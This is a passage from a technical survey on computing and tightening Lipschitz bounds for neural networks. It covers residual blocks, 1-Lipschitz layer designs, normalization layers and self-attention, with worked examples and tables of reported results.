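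A more serious concern is that the steepest inputs may not be training images. Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms for ResNet18, averaged them in pairs and computed the norms at the averaged images. These norms tended to be larger than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. They also tried adversarial examples for six small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, another set of small colour images. This raised the lower bound for three of the networks, by at most 4.5%, and lowered it for the other three. But adversarial examples are designed to make the network give wrong answers, and they need not be the steepest inputs.

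When a network has only two inputs, one can search almost all of the input region of interest. Khromov and Singh drew 45 points from three overlapping classes in the plane and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons until it classified every point correctly. They then computed the Jacobian norm at a million points in a square around the data.

| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest Jacobian norm at the 45 training points | 135.8 |
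| Largest Jacobian norm at a million points | 144.2 |
| Product | 389.1 |

Searching only the training points gave a result within 6% of the dense search, and doubling the side of the square didn't change the result. The looseness factor is therefore about 2.7. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and since the classes overlap, some training points lay close to those boundaries. Khromov and Singh think this is why a lower bound from training data works well.

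It is encouraging, but a plane is very different from a space with 150,528 dimensions, where a grid is impossible. Even in the plane, a search can badly underestimate the steepness. Scaman and Virmaux's simulated annealing found only a third of the steepness that a grid found.

Khromov and Singh mainly claim that the lower bound is close to the effective Lipschitz constant, which they define as the largest Jacobian norm on the data distribution and its neighbourhood. All their checks on image classifiers stay near real images, so the checks support this claim but don't determine the global constant. Nobody has checked inputs unlike any photograph, and real steepness there could account for some of the 40 orders of magnitude.

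Older figures for AlexNet show how much the measured gap can depend on how one searches for the network's steepest slope. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed an upper bound for its convolutional layers with a linear program, which generally gives a tighter bound than the product. The bound was about three orders of magnitude above the largest local value they found, which was of order 1. When they compared outputs for ImageNet images, the ratios were only about 10⁻³. These figures use squared distances, so in the terms used here each of these gaps is a factor of about 30. AlexNet's bound would have looked about 1,000 times too large, rather than 30, if they had only compared images. Khromov and Singh found a smaller difference on MNIST1D, where the steepest slope between two training inputs was 8.8 and the largest Jacobian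 norm was 19.4.

In wide random networks, the steepest slope anywhere provably exceeds the slope at a typical input by a factor of only about √ln(eL), so sampling a few inputs would give a value close to the maximum. It is unclear whether this holds after training. Dirksen and colleagues mention a 2026 result by Evangelidis and Krahmer that extends an upper bound to trained networks, but only in the lazy regime, where the weights stay close to their starting values. The result also requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and the bound grows exponentially with depth. The networks that Khromov and Singh trained on MNIST1D moved far from their starting weights and became about 40 to 60 times steeper at the training points.

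## What do residual connections do to the bound?

ResNet50, for which Khromov and Singh found a gap of 40 orders of magnitude, consists mostly of residual blocks, which compute x + f(x). The branch f is a small network, usually of two or three layers, and a skip connection carries x around it unchanged. Skip connections make deep networks much easier to train because gradients can flow back along them without passing through every layer. But they add a source of looseness, since the usual bound for a block can be far too large even when the Lipschitz constant of f is known exactly.

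### The 1 + Lip(f) bound

Write Lip(f) for the Lipschitz constant of f. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, derive the standard bound from the triangle inequality. For two inputs x and y, the block's outputs differ by (x − y) + (f(x) − f(y)), and the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths:

‖(x + f(x)) − (y + f(y))‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + Lip(f)) · ‖x − y‖.

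Lip(f) is usually unknown, so one replaces it with the product of the Lipschitz constants of the layers in the branch. This gives a bound for each block, and the product of these bounds is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

If f(x) = x/2, the residual block x + f(x) computes 1.5x, and the bound of 1.5 is exact. If f(x) = −x/2, the block computes x/2, so the true constant is 0.5 and the same bound is three times too large. If f(x) = −x, the block always outputs 0, so the true constant is 0, the bound is 2, and the looseness factor is infinite. The bound depends on how much the output of f can change but not on the direction of the change, so it is the same whether the branch adds to the input or cancels part of it.

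A residual block x + f(x) with Lip(f) = 1 has a Lipschitz bound of 1 + 1 = 2, so the bound for fifty blocks is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Multiplying out the fifty factors of (1 + 1) gives one term for each route through the network, because a signal can go through the branch or around it at every block. No route enlarges a change in the input, but the bound covers the case where all 2⁵⁰ contributions point the same way, as they do when every branch computes f(x) = x.

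Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that the branch's change is unlikely to align with the input's change even within one block, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If the two changes are perpendicular and equally long, the block stretches the input's change by √2 rather than 2. But this applies to a typical direction, while the Lipschitz constant depends on the worst one. If f is a large random Gaussian matrix scaled to norm 1, random-matrix theory gives the block a constant of about 1.76, so the bound of 2 is only 14% too high. Multiplying the bounds across blocks adds much more looseness. Fifty independent blocks of this kind stretch a typical direction by a factor of about 260, while the product of their bounds is about 10¹⁵.

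The addition alone cannot explain the gap for ResNet50. The sum 1 + Lip(f) is at most twice the larger of its two terms. ResNet50 has 16 residual blocks, so adding the terms instead of taking the larger one raises the product by a factor of at most 2¹⁶, or about 65,000. That leaves at least 35 of the gap's 40 orders of magnitude unexplained.

In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) studied two small residual networks trained on MNIST. Each has 18 layers, including eight residual blocks with two layers in the branch. Besides the layer-by-layer product, they computed upper bounds by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization that can analyse several layers together. They bounded the whole network directly, and also bounded each part separately and multiplied the results.

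| Bound | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical lower bound | 13.3 | 15.3 |
| Whole network analysed together | 13.6 | 101 |
| Each part analysed separately, then multiplied | 24.4 | 176 |
| Product bound | 26.0 | 343 |

The true constant of the fully connected network lies between 13.3 and 13.6, so its product is about 1.9 times too large. Tighter bounds on the individual blocks barely reduce it, which suggests that most of the excess comes from multiplying the bounds together. In the convolutional network, tighter bounds on the parts roughly halve the product, but the true constant could be anywhere from 15 to 101. Both products are far smaller than ResNet50's. Pauli and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which probably kept the branches small and each factor of 1 + Lip(f) close to 1.

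### Averaging the two paths

Many certified networks use only 1-Lipschitz layers, which never increase the distance between two inputs, so the product of their Lipschitz constants is at most 1. An ordinary residual block does not fit this scheme because its bound, 1 + Lip(f), is 1 only if f is constant. Li, Haque and colleagues left out skip connections for this reason in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019). They also wanted each layer to preserve the length of gradients during training, which requires an orthogonal Jacobian. Networks built this way already train stably, so they need skip connections less.

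Li and colleagues considered averaging the two paths instead of adding them. If f is 1-Lipschitz, then (x + f(x))/2 is too, but averaging tends to shrink changes in the input. Where f has Jacobian J, the block turns a small change v into (v + Jv)/2, which is shorter than v unless Jv = v. The block preserves the length of every change only if f is the identity plus a constant, which would make the branch useless.

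Suppose f rotates the plane by 90 degrees. The averaged block then shrinks every input change to 0.707 of its length, and fifty such blocks shrink it by a factor of 2²⁵, or about 34 million. The product bound is still 1, so it is too large by that factor.

Li and colleagues concluded that skip connections are hard to reconcile with preserving gradient lengths. This is true when a block averages its input with the branch's output, but a block that adds them can preserve lengths if the branch subtracts the right amount. If f(x) = −2x, the block computes x + f(x) = −x. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the standard bound is 1 + 2 = 3, so proving the constant requires a different argument.

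### Convex potential layers

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, designed a residual block for which such an argument exists. Their convex potential layer computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where W can be any nonzero matrix and σ is an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, such as ReLU. The branch uses the same matrix twice, the second time transposed and with a minus sign. By the chain rule, the Jacobian is

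I − (2/‖W‖²) · WᵀDW,

where I is the identity matrix and D is again the diagonal matrix of activation slopes. For any unit vector v, the number vᵀWᵀDWv is the sum of the squared coordinates of Wv, each multiplied by its slope. It is therefore at least 0 and at most ‖Wv‖², which is at most ‖W‖². Since WᵀDW is symmetric, all its eigenvalues lie between 0 and ‖W‖², and those of the Jacobian lie between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1. The norm of a symmetric matrix is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, so the Jacobian norm is never above 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

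The name comes from another way to see this. The branch is the gradient of a convex function, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent on that function. Two points that each take this step do not move apart if the step size is at most 2/‖W‖², the largest value that guarantees this.

With W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Its bound is 1, which is exact, whereas a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no skip connection needs a product of at least 2 to compute |x|. More generally, if W has a single row, the layer reflects inputs on one side of a plane and leaves the rest unchanged. A layer with a skip connection can therefore preserve the length of every small change that stays on one side of the plane.

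The guarantee depends on the value used for ‖W‖. If power iteration underestimates it by 2%, the step is about 4% too long and the layer's constant can reach 1.08. Meunier and colleagues run one round of power iteration per training step but 100 rounds before certifying.

They trained stacks of up to 1,000 convolutional layers without normalization, although the deepest ones took several epochs to start learning and were no more accurate than shallower ones. The constraint reduced accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images. Their largest constrained network reached 78.5%, compared with 85.1% when they fixed the step at 1 regardless of ‖W‖. But with the fixed step they could no longer certify anything, because the Lipschitz constant was unknown.

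### A separate step for each neuron

The largest singular value of W determines the step size for every neuron in a convex potential layer. Take W = diag(2, ½) with no bias. Then ‖W‖² is 4 and the step size is ½. When both neurons are on, the layer turns x₁ into −x₁ but x₂ only into ⅞x₂, so the second neuron has much less effect than the first.

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, give each neuron its own step. Their layer, written with the same W as above, is

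x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. It is 1-Lipschitz whenever T − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. The proof is nearly the same as before. The condition on T means that T^(−1/2)W has norm at most 1, so the eigenvalues of WᵀT⁻¹DW lie between 0 and 1, and those of the Jacobian between −1 and 1. Choosing T = ‖W‖²I gives back the convex potential layer. In the example, T = diag(4, ¼) is also allowed, and then both neurons reverse their coordinates completely.

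They call their versions SDP-based Lipschitz layers, because the condition on T is a small semidefinite program. Solving it numerically for every layer at every training step would be too slow, so they use a formula that always satisfies it:

Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |(WWᵀ)ᵢⱼ| · qⱼ/qᵢ.

The positive numbers qᵢ are extra learned parameters. Setting them all to 1 gives the scaling that Prach and Lampert used in their almost-orthogonal layers. The formula needs no power iteration, so it avoids that source of underestimates.

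The formula is not always better than a single step size, because its absolute values ignore cancellation. Suppose WWᵀ is a 3 × 3 matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. Then ‖W‖² is 3, but for any choice of the qᵢ, the formula gives at least one neuron an entry of 4 or more, and so a shorter step than in a convex potential layer.

The theorem requires an activation that acts on each coordinate separately with a slope between 0 and 1. This rules out MaxMin, which sorts pairs of values and is common in 1-Lipschitz networks. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge in an erratum that an implementation error made the accuracy figures in the original conference paper wrong, but the theorem does not depend on those figures.

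### A skip around a linear map

Hu and colleagues keep the skip connection but simplify the branch. In their architecture, LiResNet, the branch is a single linear layer and the activation comes after the sum. The block then computes

x + Wx = (I + W)x,

which is itself a linear map. Its Lipschitz constant is exactly ‖I + W‖, and power iteration can estimate this directly. If W = −½I, the result is ½ instead of 1.5. An ordinary block with two layers in its branch has the Jacobian I + W₂D(x)W₁, which changes from input to input, so no single matrix norm gives its constant.

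If W is a convolution, adding 1 to the central weight that connects each channel to itself gives a single convolution that computes the whole block, so there is no need to write out the large matrix I + W.

A LiResNet block can therefore represent only what a plain convolution of the same size can. Hu and colleagues accept this but argue that the skip connection is still useful because it helps gradients pass through a deep network. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, LiResNet's certified accuracy kept improving as they added blocks, while three architectures built from orthogonal convolutions gained nothing from extra depth.

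Computing ‖I + W‖ removes the excess inside a block but not the excess from multiplying blocks. For the random matrices of norm 1 discussed earlier, it lowers each block's factor from 2 to 1.76. Over fifty blocks, this makes the product about 600 times smaller, but still about 2 trillion. LiResNet therefore also needs a training loss that penalizes a large bound.

### Blocks that shrink their input

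Unlike LiResNet, a stack of convex potential layers has a bound of 1 however it is trained. But 1 is only an upper bound, and the true constant can be much smaller. Consider a layer with one input and two neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1. Here ‖W‖² = 2, and the layer computes

x − (ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) = x − x = 0.

The true constant is 0 because exactly one of the two neurons is on at every nonzero input. The slope would be −1 if both were on and 1 if both were off.

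The bound for a stack can also be loose when every block has a true constant of exactly 1. For example, on two-dimensional inputs, one block can set the first coordinate to 0 and keep the second, and the next block can set the second to 0 and keep the first. Together they always output 0, so the true constant of the pair is 0, while the product of the two blocks' constants is 1.

This effect can be strong even before training, when the weights are random. If W is a large square Gaussian matrix and half of the ReLUs are on, a convex potential layer shrinks a typical direction to about 83% of its length. Fifty such layers with independent weights shrink it about 12,000-fold. The true Lipschitz constant of the stack depends on the steepest direction at the steepest input, so it may be well above 1/12,000.

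Meunier and colleagues acknowledge that the effective constant of their networks is below the certified value and that their certificates may therefore be too small, but they don't report measuring it. Their indirect evidence is that the networks resisted attacks better than you would expect from their certificates. On CIFAR-10, their smallest network and a network of orthogonal layers had similar certified accuracy, but theirs was more than 10 percentage points more accurate under attacks of size 0.8. A constant below the certified value would explain this, but so would an attack that works less well on their architecture, and they used only ten gradient steps per attack.

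### What 1-Lipschitz residual networks can represent

Although these blocks lose so much, stacks of them are not limited to rather flat functions. Even when all the layers are linear, they can represent any linear 1-Lipschitz map given by a square matrix. Meunier and colleagues mistakenly state that some of these maps cannot be represented at any depth. Any square matrix with norm at most 1 is the product of an orthogonal matrix, which is itself a product of reflections, and a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The reflections are also symmetric, with eigenvalues of −1 and 1, and the linear layers that Meunier and colleagues consider can compute exactly the symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between −1 and 1.

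Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved a much more general result for functions with a single output. Networks made of such blocks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region to any accuracy, if there is no limit on width or depth. They can exactly represent any 1-Lipschitz function that is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces.

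The main step in the proof is a block that sorts two numbers. With W = (−1, 1)/√2 and no bias, a convex potential layer computes

(x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)) = (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)).

This is the MaxMin activation. Any continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of affine functions, so a chain of sorting blocks can build it one comparison at a time.

These networks begin with a linear map that produces the values to compare, and the theorem puts no explicit limit on the map's norm. The theorem only requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce in training. Murari and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem in which every layer has its own constraint. For d inputs, a width of d + 3 is enough, although the depth is still unlimited. The network carries a copy of the input through all its layers, computes each linear piece as needed,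 and uses the three additional coordinates to track the comparisons.

The second construction also shows how much a bound can depend on the choice of norm. A linear map between blocks that keeps the copy of the input and computes a new piece of slope 1 from it has a spectral norm of √2. Fifty such maps give a product of 2²⁵, or about 34 million, for a network whose true constant is at most 1. To prove the correct bound, one can treat the copy as one group of coordinates and each additional coordinate as its own group, then measure a change by the length of its longest group, which no layer increases.

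Both theorems establish only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. They also do not fully cover the networks people have trained. Earlier implementations, including that of Meunier and colleagues, limit the norm of the first linear map to 1, and it is not known whether networks with this limit can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. For functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a classifier, Murari and colleagues proved that residual networks can come arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function, but the approximating networks may have a Lipschitz constant above 1.

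## What do normalization layers do to the bound?

In ResNet50, adding the skip connections accounts for at most 5 of the 40 orders of magnitude between the product and the lower bound. The branches also contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each channel of an image's features to a standard spread. Transformers usually have layer normalization or RMSNorm instead, which rescale each feature vector by its own spread. All these layers make training faster and more stable, but because they divide by a measure of spread, they can greatly amplify changes when the spread is small.

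With batch normalization, much of the bound's looseness can come from bounding the layer separately from the weights before it. Layer normalization is different because its true global Lipschitz constant can be very large.

### Merging batch normalization into the weights

During training, batch normalization computes the mean and variance of each channel over the current batch of examples. At test time it uses stored averages, μᵢ and σᵢ², and turns the value xᵢ in channel i into

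γᵢ · (xᵢ − μᵢ) / √(σᵢ² + ε) + βᵢ.

The network learns γᵢ and βᵢ, and ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. Everything except xᵢ is fixed, so the layer multiplies channel i by sᵢ = γᵢ/√(σᵢ² + ε) and adds a constant. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest |sᵢ|.

If the layer before it is linear with weight matrix W, the two together are a single linear layer with matrix diag(s)W. For example, take

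W = diag(10, 0.1) and s = (0.1, 10).

Suppose a linear layer and the batch normalization layer after it each have norm 10, but their matrices multiply to the identity. The product of the separate norms is 100, while the merged matrix has norm 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid this excess by computing one norm for batch normalization and the linear layers that precede it.

In some residual networks, batch normalization comes directly after the addition of the two paths, so there is no single weight matrix before it to absorb its scales. If a ReLU and another linear layer follow, diagonal rescaling can move the scales into that layer's weights. A negative scale leaves a sign change before the ReLU, but this sign change has norm 1.

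### Why the two norms are mismatched

The example is artificial, but batch normalization tends to produce this kind of mismatch. Channels with larger weights usually have larger variances, so the layer gives them smaller scales.

Suppose the inputs to W are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The standard deviation of channel i is then the length of row i of W. If every γᵢ is 1 and ε is negligible, merging the normalization into W divides each row by its own length, so every row of the merged matrix has length 1. If the rows are also perpendicular, the merged matrix has norm 1. The product of the separate norms is instead the length of the longest row divided by that of the shortest, because the longest row sets the weight norm and the shortest sets the largest normalization scale. This ratio can be arbitrarily large.

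Khromov and Singh used a separate rule for normalization layers, so this mismatch may explain part of ResNet50's gap. The longest path through the network has 49 convolutions, each followed by batch normalization. If multiplying the separate norms overestimated each pair's norm by a factor of five, the bound for this path would be about 34 orders of magnitude too large. The actual factor per pair could be smaller or larger.

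Merging can't remove misalignment between one merged layer and the next. If one layer shrinks a coordinate to a hundredth of its size and batch normalization in the next layer restores it, the second merged layer has a norm of at least 100, although the pair's true Lipschitz constant may be 1.

### Shrinking the weights before normalization

Dividing W by 10 also divides the standard deviation of every channel by 10. Batch normalization then multiplies each channel by a scale ten times larger, so the output is unchanged apart from the small effect of ε. During training, the scales adjust immediately. At test time, the function differs until the stored variances have been updated to match the new W. Dividing a weight matrix that feeds into batch normalization by its spectral norm therefore sets its norm to 1 but has no lasting effect on the function.

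Rescaling each row by a different positive number also leaves the function and the merged norm unchanged, but it changes the product of the separate norms.

Unlike rescaling, clipping lowers only the singular values above a chosen limit. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, clipped a convolution in a small network trained on MNIST. As they lowered the limit, the norm of the following batch normalization layer grew, and the combined norm of the two layers fell only slightly. In a ResNet-18 with every convolution clipped to 1, some of the combined norms were still far above 1.

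Controlling the weights can still have some effect. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) reports that penalizing the norms of the convolutions in a ResNet-18 also reduced the merged norms. A penalty can change the direction of the weights, which batch normalization does not undo.

### Batch statistics during training

During training, a batch normalization layer's output for one image depends on the other images in the batch, because the layer computes the mean and variance from all of them. It therefore has no Lipschitz constant as a function of a single image unless one fixes the rest of the batch. One can instead treat the whole batch as one long input. *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) gives a bound of 2/√ε for this map with γ = 1, or about 632 for ε = 10⁻⁵.

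Gouk and colleagues avoid the problem by bounding the layer as if its statistics were fixed. They use the largest |γᵢ|/σᵢ, computing σᵢ from a moving average of the variance because single-batch estimates are noisy. Leaving out ε makes the value slightly larger, so it remains a valid bound for the test-time layer. After each training step, they scale down any layer whose norm exceeds a limit λ, which for batch normalization means scaling down γ. They bound batch normalization separately from the convolution, so the product of the two norms can be far above the norm of the merged layer.

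In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved that the true Lipschitz constant of the training-time map can grow exponentially with depth. This can happen even if every weight matrix is orthogonal, there is no nonlinear activation, and the inputs to normalization stay well away from zero. Multiplying only the weight norms in such a network would give 1.

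The proof compares two nearly identical batches, each written as a matrix with one row per example. The first batch's features are linearly dependent, so its matrix does not have full rank, while the second batch's matrix does. Suitable orthogonal matrices rotate the features between normalization steps, and each normalization step enlarges the tiny independent part of the second batch. After many layers, the second batch's features are far from linearly dependent while the first batch's are still dependent, so the two outputs are far apart.

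Fixing the statistics does not remove this steepness. If one stores the statistics of the second batch, the network becomes a single linear map that still has to enlarge an exponentially small part of the batch to ordinary size, so its norm is exponentially large. The proof uses weights chosen for this purpose, so it doesn't show how steep trained networks are. In experiments on three image datasets, Soleymani and colleagues found that noise in new directions reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise within the image's original subspace. This result fits the proposed mechanism, but the experiments did not measure the Lipschitz constant.

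### Layer normalization and RMSNorm

Layer normalization computes a mean and variance over the D features of a single vector x, so it does not mix examples. Let y be x with its mean subtracted, and let σ² be the variance of its features. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the output is y/√(σ² + ε), and the Jacobian is

J(x) = (1/√(σ² + ε)) · (I − 11ᵀ/D − yyᵀ/(D(σ² + ε))),

where 1 in bold type would usually denote the vector of ones, and 11ᵀ is the D × D matrix of ones. Adding the same number to every feature has no effect on the output. Stretching y has little effect either when σ² is much larger than ε, because the layer divides by the new spread. The layer multiplies a small change in any other perpendicular direction by 1/√(σ² + ε). With three or more features, this is the Jacobian norm.

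If ε = 0, the norm is 1/σ, which grows without limit as the variance goes to zero. With two features, the output even jumps, since the input (t, −t) gives (1, −1) for every positive t and (−1, 1) for every negative t.

For positive ε, the norm reaches its maximum of 1/√ε when all the features are equal. With learned scales γ, the norm is at most max|γ|/√ε. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) derives the same Jacobian but obtains only a loose bound from it, whereas the calculation above gives the exact constant for γ = 1.

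RMSNorm does not subtract the mean. It divides x by r = √(‖x‖²/D + ε), and its Jacobian is

J(x) = (1/r) · (I − xxᵀ/(D r²)).

The Jacobian of RMSNorm has norm 1/r when there are two or more features, so RMSNorm has the same cap as layer normalization. RMSNorm reaches the cap only at the zero vector, while layer normalization reaches it at every vector whose features are all equal.

For ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1, the cap is about 316, so 24 normalization layers contribute a factor of about 10⁶⁰. A 12-layer transformer typically has 24, with one before attention and one before the feedforward network in each layer. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) bounds each transformer layer by (1 + N·A)(1 + N·F), where N, A and F are the bounds for normalization, attention and the feedforward network. Even if A and F were both 1, the product over 12 layers would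 be about 10⁶⁰.

### The variances met in practice

The cap applies only where the features are almost equal. The table shows how quickly the Jacobian norm falls as their standard deviation grows, again for ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1.

| Standard deviation σ | Jacobian norm | Product over 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 0.01 | 95 | 3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

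If the standard deviations are around 1, normalization adds almost nothing to the sensitivity near ordinary inputs. They may well be larger in deep networks, which would make the normalization Jacobians smaller. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) derives how variance accumulates with depth in language models that apply RMSNorm before each sublayer. This derivation is theoretical, however, and does not rule out a few inputs with very small variance.

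A global bound has to cover those inputs, and some networks do attain the factor of 10⁶⁰. Suppose 24 layer normalizations follow one another with γ = 1, β = 0 and nothing between them. If all the input features are equal, the first layer outputs zero, and so does every later one. All 24 Jacobians then reach their maximum norm and stretch the same directions, so the true Lipschitz constant is 10⁶⁰, exactly the product of the layer bounds. Weights and biases between the layers may prevent this, but one would have to prove that they do.

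A slope of 10⁶⁰ can extend over only a tiny distance. With 1,024 features, γ = 1 and β = 0, the output of layer normalization has length at most 32, so two outputs are at most 64 apart. The slope could therefore continue for at most 64/10⁶⁰, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent. Even the exact global constant is almost useless for estimating sensitivity to changes of ordinary size, so a better global bound would not help.

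Proving that the variance stays above some minimum gives a smaller bound. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) first assumes that the inputs to normalization stay away from zero, then shows that ε makes this assumption unnecessary. But a bound that relies on ε alone again includes the factor of 316.

### Subtracting only the mean

CenterNorm avoids the division altogether. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, a vision transformer designed to have a finite Lipschitz constant, define it as

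γ ⊙ (D/(D − 1)) · (x − mean of x) + β,

where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting the mean is a linear map with one singular value of 0 and the rest equal to 1, as *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023) also notes. With γ = 1, CenterNorm therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly D/(D − 1). For 768 features this is 1.0013, and 24 such layers contribute a factor of only 1.03.

Qi and colleagues compared normalization layers by training their smallest model on ImageNet for 100 epochs. They did not use warmup, the common practice of starting with a very low learning rate and raising it gradually.

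| Normalization | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Did not converge |
| None | 80.3% |
| CenterNorm | 81.6% |

CenterNorm did not reduce accuracy in this comparison, but the comparison did not include layer normalization with warmup, which is how transformers with layer normalization are usually trained. After 300 epochs, the model with CenterNorm reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for a standard transformer of similar size. The CenterNorm model also had different attention, extra convolutions and small weights on its residual branches, so CenterNorm may not be the reason for the gain.

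CenterNorm also does not keep activations at a fixed size, so the rest of the network has to control their size. In LipsFormer, training diverged when the initial weight on the residual branches was 0.4 instead of 0.2. γ can also grow during training. Qi and colleagues point out that one could limit it, but their guarantee covers the network at initialization.

*LipShiFT* (2025), a vision transformer built for certification, uses CenterNorm instead of group normalization, which divides by the standard deviation of each group of channels. The paper takes the largest |γ| as CenterNorm's Lipschitz constant. If the layer includes the factor D/(D − 1), a strictly valid bound must include it too.

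### Limiting or removing batch normalization

Limiting batch normalization too strictly can prevent a network from training. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) first divided each batch normalization layer's output by the largest of the layer's scales, so that the layer's Lipschitz constant was 1. Their models tended to diverge or failed to train from the start. They then gave each layer a learned upper limit on its constant and penalized large limits during training.

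With this change, convolutions of norm 1 and a smoother activation, a ResNet-18 reached 77.30% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.42% for the standard network. An epoch took about 160 seconds instead of 100. The average gradient norm of its loss on test images was 22.0, slightly above the standard network's 19.7. Limiting each layer can therefore reduce accuracy very little without making the function flatter near the data.

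Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared separate and joint limits in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and the larger DLA. They clipped the Lipschitz constant of each convolution to 1. For the joint limit, they clipped each convolution together with the batch normalization after it.

| Treatment of batch normalization | ResNet-18 | DLA |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 95.28% | 95.53% |
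| Joint limit of 1 with the convolution | 94.63% | 95.02% |
| Separate limit of 1 | 90.59% | 89.27% |
| Removed | 92.08% | Near chance |

The separate limit lowers accuracy by about 5 to 6 percentage points, and the joint limit lowers it by less than 1. This advantage may come partly from a weaker constraint, because the merged norms in the jointly limited ResNet-18 were still approaching 1. That network was also less accurate than the separately limited one under one of two standard attacks (34% compared with 42%), and about as accurate under the other.

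Removing batch normalization from the ResNet-18 raised its accuracy under the first of these attacks from 24% to 56% and lowered its accuracy on unperturbed images by about 3 points. The result depends heavily on the method used to control the convolutions. With three of the four other clipping methods tested, accuracy without batch normalization fell below 70%. Under the default training settings, DLA did not learn without batch normalization.

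A separate limit is less harmful if it doesn't have to be 1. Gouk and colleagues chose their limit, λ, for accuracy, and combining their method with batch normalization raised a 19-layer convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.45% to 93.25%. With their method alone, the network reached 88.98%. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues applied the same method to ResNet-18 with a limit of 1 on every layer, accuracy fell to 27%. A limit above 1 may help a network generalize, but the product can still grow exponentially with depth.

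## Can attention and whole transformers be bounded layer by layer?

Attention combines information from different parts of a transformer's input. Its standard form has no global Lipschitz constant, so multiplying the layers' constants gives no finite bound for an ordinary transformer. Researchers get a finite bound either by limiting the size of attention's inputs or by changing attention itself. The resulting bounds for whole transformers can be small, but so far only when the task is easy or accuracy falls sharply.

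The input to attention is a sequence of n vectors called tokens, which stand for pieces of words or patches of an image. Attention replaces each token xᵢ with a weighted average,

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · Vxⱼ.

To find the weights Pᵢⱼ, it computes a score (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ)/√k for every token xⱼ, where k is the number of coordinates of Qxᵢ. It then applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so the weights add up to 1. Q, K and V are learned matrices, and the vectors Qxᵢ, Kxᵢ and Vxᵢ are called queries, keys and values.

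Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½. But the attention scores fed into it have no finite Lipschitz constant, because they multiply one token by another. A product of two inputs, like x², gets steeper without limit as the inputs grow.

### Two tokens are enough

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proves that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz, starting with tokens that are single numbers. Set Q, K and V to 1. The slope of fᵢ with respect to its own token is then

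∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = Pᵢᵢ + Varᵢ + Pᵢᵢ · xᵢ(xᵢ − fᵢ),

where Varᵢ is the variance of the tokens under the weights Pᵢⱼ. The first term is the direct effect of xᵢ on the average. The variance appears because raising xᵢ raises the score of each token xⱼ at rate xⱼ, which shifts weight from small tokens to large ones. The last term is a correction for the score of xᵢ with itself, which changes twice as fast.

If xᵢ = 0, all the scores are 0, all the weights equal 1/n, and the last term disappears. The slope is then 1/n plus the ordinary variance of the tokens. Doubling every token quadruples the variance, so the slope has no upper limit.

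If there are two tokens, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = t, each has weight ½. Then f₁ is t/2, the variance is t²/4, and the slope is ½ + t²/4.

| t | Slope of f₁ with respect to x₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 2,500.5 |

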